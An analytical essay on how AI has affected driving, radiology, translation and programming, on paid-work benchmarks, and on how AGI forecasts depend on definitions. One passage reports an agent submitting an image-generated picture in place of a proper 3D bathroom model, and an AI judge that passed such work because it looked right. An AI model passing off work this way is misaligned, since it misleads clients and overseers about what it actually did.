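In driving, radiology, translation and programming, customers care more about the result than about who does the work. AI has been used in these fields long enough for us to compare early forecasts with what happened.

### Driving

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers would struggle to turn left across oncoming traffic, because nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows. Google started work on self-driving cars five years later. In 2019 Elon Musk made the opposite mistake, expecting Tesla to have a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. By 2021 he had concluded that self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI". If so, a specialised system would probably not be enough.

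Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has tested this claim. Its cars combine detailed maps with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and they carry passengers only in areas the company has prepared. Waymo (2023) reported the first million miles without a human driver about 14 years after the project began. The company gives a total of 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so the next 270 million took less than three and a half years. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.5 million rides in the state in September, or 51,000 a day. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that the company planned to complete within a week.

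Waymo also estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. For crashes in which somebody was hurt, some of the figures are:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
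| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

These are the company's own calculations, and the human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo adjusts the human injury figures upwards to allow for this. It does not adjust the figures for crashes in which an airbag inflated, where the difference is also 82%, so the adjustment does not explain the result. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. Deaths alone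 are still too rare to compare. The US has a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have caused about three over the whole distance Waymo has driven.

A specialised system can therefore take over the driving in a taxi driver's job, at least in the cities where Waymo operates. But the system is less narrow than it used to be. In December 2025 Waymo said that its software included a model for interpreting rare and confusing scenes, trained with the help of Google's general-purpose Gemini. Broad knowledge may be most useful in such cases, which long held up self-driving.

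Waymo has also had little effect on drivers as a group so far. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, more than 10,000 times the distance Waymo's cars have covered in total. Nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars now drive in California are without a passenger, although human taxi drivers also spend a lot of time driving empty. If every occupation needed 14 years of engineering, as Waymo did before its first million miles, narrow systems could still transform the economy, but only if investors paid for many such projects at once.

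### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 900 AI devices for radiology, about three quarters of all the AI devices on its list. Most have a very narrow use, such as looking for signs of a stroke on a brain scan or a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Some clearly save work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial there with about 106,000 women, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk, and most of those with low scores went to only one radiologist. The number of readings fell by 44%, and screening found 29% more cancers.

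Hospitals nevertheless kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses hundreds of AI models, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, and US radiology training programmes offered a record number of places that year. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

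A study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on things like talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software read every image instantly and perfectly, a radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many patients. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than that factor, and cheaper, faster scans give doctors a reason to order more.

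Narrow tools are also limited by their scope, which better accuracy would not widen. A radiologist reading a chest scan looks for any abnormality, including ones that nobody asked about. A hospital would need many single-purpose tools to check for as much, and would still miss any condition for which nobody had built one. A general model that could read any scan might fit the job much better, but it would be subject to the same limit of 1.6 unless it also took over some of the radiologist's other work.

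### Translation and programming

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2024 as their median date for machines translating most kinds of text about as well as a fluent amateur. The forecast was roughly right. The winning system in machine translation's main annual competition in 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, which human judges put in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. One of its strongest rivals was Tower, a general model that the translation company Unbabel had trained further for translation.

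The effect on employment began earlier, with specialised systems. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared parts of the United States where Google Translate use had grown at different rates. They estimated in 2025 that machine translation had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. That is a large number for an occupation of fewer than 100,000 people, although the occupation still grew. Of the four cases, this one probably best supports the view that narrow AI alone can change a labour market.

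Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast gave a 48% probability of automation for computer programmers, who in the official classification mostly write code to somebody else's specification, and only 4% for applications developers, who also decide what the software should do. A *Washington Post* analysis of government data in March 2025 found that employment of programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while that of developers had barely changed. The match is striking but may be partly luck, since interest rates had risen, technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and employers may have stopped using the older job title.

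General models also replaced specialised ones in programming. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, first ran on OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on code. OpenAI withdrew Codex in 2023 and directed its users to general models. Today's coding agents combine a general model with software that lets it edit files and run tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of work in public code repositories, according to the leaderboard of Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI.

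### Why task shares do not add up to jobs

A score of 99.4% at changing code measures how well AI does that task, not how much of a programmer's job it can do. Forecasters often make a similar mistake when they infer how much of a job AI can do from how many of its tasks AI could help with. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated that language models and software built on them could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of US workers, where affecting a task meant halving the time it took. They did not forecast how many of those workers would lose their jobs.

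Even a correct estimate of the share of tasks AI can do is not enough to predict employment. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI takes over nine of them completely. Firms then need a tenth as many workers if customers buy the same amount as before, and the same number of workers if customers buy ten times as much. The task-based model accounts for this across a whole economy, but employment in a single occupation depends on how much more people buy as the price falls.

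Reliability causes a separate problem. If a job needs 20 independent steps and a system does each correctly 95% of the time, it completes all of them only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36% of the time. To complete the whole job 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. That means reducing its errors from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 390, which could take longer than reaching 95% did.

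As in Goldfeder and colleagues' similar calculation for text prediction, correcting mistakes improves the odds. If the system or a person checking its work fixes half of them, the chance of finishing correctly rises to 60%. If the mistakes all occur on the same difficult 5% of jobs, the system completes the other 95% correctly, and a firm that can recognise the difficult jobs can give them to a person. Waymo's cars do something similar when they request advice from remote staff. A narrow system that stops when it reaches a difficult job can therefore be much more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

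Jobs also include work that is not on any list of tasks, such as noticing that a doctor has ordered the wrong scan. One benchmark on the Scale Labs leaderboard tests whether agents recognise that they lack information and ask a useful question. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%. An employee who left a third of the necessary questions unasked would need close supervision, however good the rest of their work was.

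### Two tests on paid work

Researchers have tried to get closer to real jobs by testing models on work people are paid to do. The two best-known tests gave very different results when they appeared in autumn 2025.

OpenAI built the first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mainly digital work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and these take an expert seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer from a spreadsheet of prices.

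To grade 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

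Presentation affected the grades. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint presentations, although the two formats were also used for different kinds of work. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its layouts and correct obvious faults, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients care about presentation too, so the results are still meaningful, but an expert comparing two reports for an hour may miss an error that a company discovers a month later.

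The second test is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, mostly bought finished projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, together with the client's instructions and files. They ended up with 240 projects, which had taken the freelancers 29 hours and cost $633 on average. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. An agent gets the same instructions and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best published results have been:

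| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |

GPT-6 Astra is just behind with 20.8%. The difference is one project out of 240, which is too small to show which model is better.

Part of the rise may come from better conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving agents up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it. But the model also matters, since Opus 4.8 completed only 8.3% of projects under nearly the same conditions as Fable 5. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50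 for Opus 4.8, because it costs more to run. If every attempt had used the full $150, each project that Fable 5 completed would have cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged.

### Why the scores differ so much

The gap between 74% and 4% in February 2026 is not mainly due to stricter graders, since both tests asked whether the AI's work was at least as good as a professional's. Project length doesn't seem to explain it either. The projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks on average, but the Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success rate did not fall as human working time rose from hours to days. That is also why time horizons fit this benchmark badly.

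Differences in the kind of work explain more. Over half of GDPval's tasks are research, and the product is usually a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, because evaluators had to judge the results in a web browser. It excludes back-end programming for the same reason, although agents are good at programming. Mazeika and colleagues analysed the early failures and found that 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete (some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes) and 18% contained corrupted files.

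Faults of this kind are easy to spot, but others are not. In one project, the agent had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface detail. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed only 6.3%. The judge had worked well on earlier models but failed once the work became good enough to look right. This supports Catalini and colleagues' warning about using AI to check AI.

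Human evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time in the original study, compared with 71% on GDPval. But almost every submission in the original study failed, so two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also have agreed 94% of the time. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the evaluations were reliable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets harder to judge.

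The two scores are therefore best understood as results for different parts of the same uneven profile, and neither is the share of jobs that AI can do. Both tests give the worker all the necessary information at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context, and they excluded tasks that depended on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, teamwork and anything else that involves dealing with the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not mean that AI had replaced professionals, who would instead delegate more of their work and spend more time checking it, much as programmers now do.

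GDPval also suggests how useful an unreliable system can be. Suppose an expert lets a model attempt a seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the model has failed. If the model succeeds 47.6% of the time, she spends an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, and saves a third of her time. If it succeeds 74% of the time, she saves about 60%. The savings disappear if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or if she can't tell when the model has failed.

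Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system able to do all current remote work, without having merely trained for the test, would probably have general skills and could take on new jobs as they appeared. A calculator, by contrast, automated the work of people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. A large collection of narrow systems might get the same score as a general system but need a new system for each new job. A benchmark of existing projects can't distinguish such a collection from a general system.

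### From code to products

Those freelancers' market has changed less than the benchmark scores might suggest. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's education, ratings and job history became about 8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients apparently cared less about expertise once a cheaper freelancer could use AI to produce similar work.

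Other work on the platform is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, though freelancers earned 13% less per contract. Both companies have an interest in presenting AI as good for freelancers, but reporting lower earnings per contract doesn't obviously serve that interest.

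Software firms provide the most detailed evidence on output. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, had reached 2.09 times its baseline. But more changes don't necessarily mean more software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

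This is about what we would expect if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose that it accounts for 36% of the work behind a release, the same share that reading images has in radiology. If AI makes programmers 2.8 times as fast at writing code and changes nothing else, the number of releases can rise by a factor of

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30.

That explanation fits the result, but others are possible. Some of the extra code may have little value, or teams may be putting more changes into each release. The flat downloads are harder to interpret because people have limited time to use software, and better products may take users from each other without raising the total.

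Nick Bloom, an economist at Stanford, said in Upwork's announcement that most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives had seen little measurable effect from AI so far. Some may have gained in ways they couldn't measure, for example if employees used the time they saved to work more carefully.

### Adoption and young workers

Few firms would show large effects in any case, because most do not use AI yet. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in 2026, with the question unchanged. At that rate, reaching 80% would take almost ten more years, though new technologies often spread faster once they become familiar. The surveys give a corner shop and a bank equal weight, although the bank is more likely to use AI. They also count a firm as a user even if only one employee occasionally drafts emails with it.

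The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. In their August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is relative, so it could arise if employment fell by only 5% in the exposed group and grew by 17% in the other.

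AI could plausibly have this effect, because beginners often do the well-defined work that language models do best, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. But the jobs most exposed to AI are also mostly ones people can do from home, and remote work makes it harder to train beginners. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large firm and found that those who sat near their team got more comments on their code, and that this mattered most for the newest engineers. Employers who moved to remote work might therefore have begun to prefer experienced applicants even without ChatGPT.

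In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they left out occupations suited to remote work. This suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation, though it could account for part of the gap. A better test would compare firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times but had similar remote-work rules.

### Whether adoption or ability sets the pace

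Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected slow effects like these. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate three steps that people often treat as one: making a more capable model, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is usually the slowest. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else where it was. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around small motors on each machine.

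Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence of safety. On this view, whether AI is narrow or general matters little for the timing. A more general model reduces the work needed to get a computer to do something new, but a hospital still has to rewrite its procedures, and someone still has to decide who is liable when the model makes a mistake. Radiology fits this view well, and so does Waymo, which still needs permits, vehicles and depots in every new city.

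The best reply is that generality could speed up adoption. Firms had to reorganize their factories around electric motors because a motor couldn't learn how a factory worked. An AI system that could read a firm's documents, use its existing software, ask questions and learn from mistakes would require much less reorganization, as a new employee does. New firms could also organize around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that were slow to change.

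Barnett's argument about the cost of training also applies here. Suppose a hospital needs three months of staff time to approve, install and learn each narrow tool. A hundred tools would take 25 years of staff time. A general system that took a year of staff time to install and a week for each of the same hundred uses would take about three years. The time needed for adoption might therefore hold back narrow systems much more than a general one, even if they were just as good at every task.

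Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a week per use is optimistic, since someone would still have to show that the general system was safe for each kind of scan. Programming gives the original reply some support, though. Developers took up general coding agents within a few years, partly because the agents work on the files and tests that a project already has. Programmers can also undo most mistakes, which isn't true in surgery or driving, so it is unclear how much of that speed came from generality. The Census figures can't settle the question either, because they cover a period in which no available system learned a job the way an employee does. If such a system appeared and firms still took decades to use it, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about what limits the speed of adoption.

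## How forecasts change with the definition of the target

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will take decades to spread is compatible with a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, because the two concern different events. A forecaster might be predicting when machines could do a particular job, when a single system could do every job, or when employers will stop hiring people for a job. Some of the widest disagreements about dates come largely from these differences in definition, though at least one of the most important does not.

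### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts tells both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a juror.

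One AGI or thousands of narrow programs could meet either definition, so these are forecasts of what AI can do in total.

An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. FAOL should then come no later than HLMI, but the researchers have always put it much later:

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
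|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first FAOL date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put FAOL 122 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the figures for 2022 and 2023. The last row comes from a survey published in September 2026 and described in a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, so they had not seen any models from 2025 or 2026.

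To get these dates, the organisers turn each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. If one researcher thinks HLMI is 90% likely by 2047 and another thinks it is 10% likely, the average is 50%, although neither thinks it is 50% likely.

The gap is much smaller at the 10% probability level. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast probability reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, a gap of ten years. Many researchers who answered the FAOL question seem to have thought that at least a few occupations would not become fully automatable for a century or more.

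*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible causes without choosing between them. One is the framing of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation harder to imagine than reading only the words "every task" does.

Another possible explanation is that respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance of a disruption that prevents automation altogether. Her overall probability reaches 50% only when her probability without disruption reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That could add many years to her forecast if her probability rises slowly, but it is unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

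The last possibility is that people don't think of an occupation as the sum of its tasks. A researcher might read "every task" as a long list of separate skills, and think that combining them into a job takes much longer. If so, the gap partly reflects an expectation that task-specific systems will struggle with whole jobs, which would count against the case for narrow AI. However, different people gave the two dates, so no respondent was reasoning from one to the other. AI Impacts could test the framing explanation by asking some respondents about FAOL without the questions about particular jobs.

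A 2024 AI Impacts reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the HLMI figures had been reported far more widely, so most readers see only the earlier date. The reanalysis combined the two questions into one estimate. This avoids choosing the more exciting number, but if the questions measure different things, the combined date does not forecast either of them.

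### Nearly all the work

A small change in the share of work that AI must be able to do can move a forecast by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. In the median forecasts, AI had an even chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years.

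A transformation might require automating a smaller share of tasks than either of these. In the example with free machines, an elasticity of 0.5 and workers able to move between tasks, automating about 78% of tasks was enough to match the growth since the Industrial Revolution. The same respondents expected 60% of tasks to be automatable by 2028 and 90% by 2043. A straight line between those forecasts reaches 78% in about 2037. This date is only a rough guide to when transformative AI might arrive, because it ignores the time needed to build and adopt the machines, but it is long before the researchers' date for 99%.

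In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts separately when AI will be able to do jobs and when it will actually do them. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", the further time until AI does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it is less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is less than 10. A reader who used his AGI date to predict when office employment would fall could therefore be wrong by a decade.

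*A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that most optimistic growth forecasts from banks and consultants don't assume AGI. They treat generative AI as a technology like the steam engine or the internet, and some estimate that it could double productivity growth, which would mean GDP growth of around 3% a year. These forecasts support the view that AI short of AGI can matter a good deal to the economy, but not that it can produce the explosive growth some people expect from AGI.

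### Metaculus's two questions

Newspapers often quote Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, for the date of AGI. It has two questions on the subject, and each requires one system to pass four tests:

| Question | Test | Has any system passed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | A text-only Turing test of the kind needed for the Loebner Silver Prize | Nearly, in shorter conversations |
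| Weakly general AI | 90% on WinoGrande or a similar test of working out what a pronoun refers to | Yes |
| Weakly general AI | Better than 75% of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | The score, yes |
| Weakly general AI | Exploring all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | The rooms, yes |
| General AI | A two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, including images and audio | No well-known case |
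| General AI | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari with a robot, from written instructions | No well-known case |
| General AI | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on the MMLU knowledge test | The average, yes |
| General AI | Solving 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming set at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

Some of the separate results are several years old. Google's PaLM 2 scored 90.9% on WinoGrande in 2023. That same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did better than 89% of students on SAT mathematics, but it did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't check how many exams the model had seen. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

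Researchers at Uber built Go-Explore, a program that explored *Montezuma's Revenge* thoroughly but needed billions of frames to do it. The 100-hour limit allows only about 22 million, at 60 frames a second. The limit therefore turns a test of skill into a test of learning speed, much as Chollet would want.

The problem with the MMLU condition is that some of the test's official answers are wrong. Several models have averaged over 90%, but Aryo Gema and colleagues found in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they checked contained errors. A model that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75% in that subject.

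Both questions also require the system to be unified, meaning integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or describe what it is doing while it plays the game. Metaculus included this condition to exclude a set of specialised programs combined to pass the tests. PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Go-Explore would not count as one system even if a company sold them as a single product.

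This condition excludes Drexler's services by definition. A collection of narrow systems could transform the economy without either question resolving, so the Metaculus dates are not forecasts of transformative AI. The condition is also hard to apply to current products. A general model that calls a chess engine can discuss the game and report the engine's move, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether that is one system or two.

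Requiring one system to pass all four tests also delays the date for practical reasons. If a new model had an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it would pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Somebody must also run the tests and announce the result, and companies have little reason to try their best model on a 1984 video game.

On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for general AI (about 1,900). Much of the four-year difference is probably due to the general AI question's requirement that the system be able to assemble a model Ferrari. AEI reported that the general AI date moved from March 2030 to November 2032 between February and April 2025. By July 2026 it was only a month earlier, although language models had improved a great deal. That makes sense if forecasters think robotics is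 the main obstacle. An economist interested only in office work would do better to ignore the general AI date.

### A panel that expects 2050 and a team that expects 2027

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

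Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Somebody who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so her unconditional median would be later than 2050. The forecasts are also for when most panel members will agree that AGI has arrived, so they include any time it takes to persuade the panel.

According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has corrected this kind of wording before. Its first report said that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that the experts had actually estimated how many panel members would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to what happened. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but thought that 23% of her colleagues would misjudge it, would also have answered 23%.

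Under a looser definition, 22.3% of 103 researchers polled in October 2026 said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. This standard is much easier to meet than "every occupation". The poll was small and its respondents may not resemble the panel, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in results.

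The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from a narrower target, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group uses a model to estimate how long it would take to get from there to two broader milestones: a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's human researchers, and "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

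Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple way to date the automated coder. If AI currently makes engineers U times as fast, and U − 1 doubles every d months, the months left until the speed-up reaches U* are

d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. These estimates give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, until May 2028. A doubling time of 10 months would move the date to early 2030, and a current speed-up of only 1.2 would move it to about May 2029. The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the three forecasters used their judgement to adjust its output. Their medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

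Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving by October 2070, so his median alone doesn't show how uncertain he was.

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

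Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the panel's 2050 and the group's 2027, so the group and the panel really do disagree. An automated coder is much narrower than the panel's AGI, but TED-AI covers nearly the same range of work and has to outperform top experts, not just a 90th-percentile professional.

Another difference is that the AI Futures forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development. The panel also answered about six months before METR's estimate appeared. However, the main disagreement is probably over whether automating AI research would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else. The AI Futures model derives its broad milestones from that step. If the research ability stays narrow, as Cunningham and colleagues think it might for a while, the automated coder could arrive when the model forecasts and TED-AI decades later.

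### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on single benchmarks. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of contest problems. They expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median AI expert expected 2030, but AI reached gold in 2025.

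The AI Impacts dates have moved in the same direction. The forecast time to HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 years in the 2024 survey, although only eight years had passed. A good forecaster's revisions should be as likely to go one way as the other, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. Repeated moves towards the present therefore suggest that the earlier dates were too late. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the respondents changed each time. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers widened their invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, the year the date moved by 13 years.

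Forecasters who infer economic effects from benchmarks have tended to err the other way. Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is the best-known example, and law is another. In March 2023 GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, and Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks. But the National Association for Law Placement reported that American law graduates of 2024 had the highest employment rate on record. A year was too short for firms to reorganise, so this is evidence about the speed of the effect, not its eventual size.

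Programming gives a cleaner test because METR ran a randomised experiment. By early 2025 the best models could fix more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time taken by 38%, and economists predicted 39%, but the developers took 19% longer with AI.

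That slowdown was specific to experienced people working on familiar code with the tools of the time. Lifland and colleagues report in their August update that a later METR study found AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The experts were too optimistic about 2025, but it would also have been wrong to treat the slowdown as permanent.

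The most detailed forecast we can grade is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project. Published in April 2025, it describes coding automation leading to superintelligence within about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028 and others on the team had later medians. The post suggests reading *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

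In August 2026 the team judged that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", and its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind were both accurate. But China had not merged its AI projects, as the scenario said it would, and AI companies' security was worse than predicted. The largest numerical error was in how much AI would matter to the public, although the team wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey to measure that.

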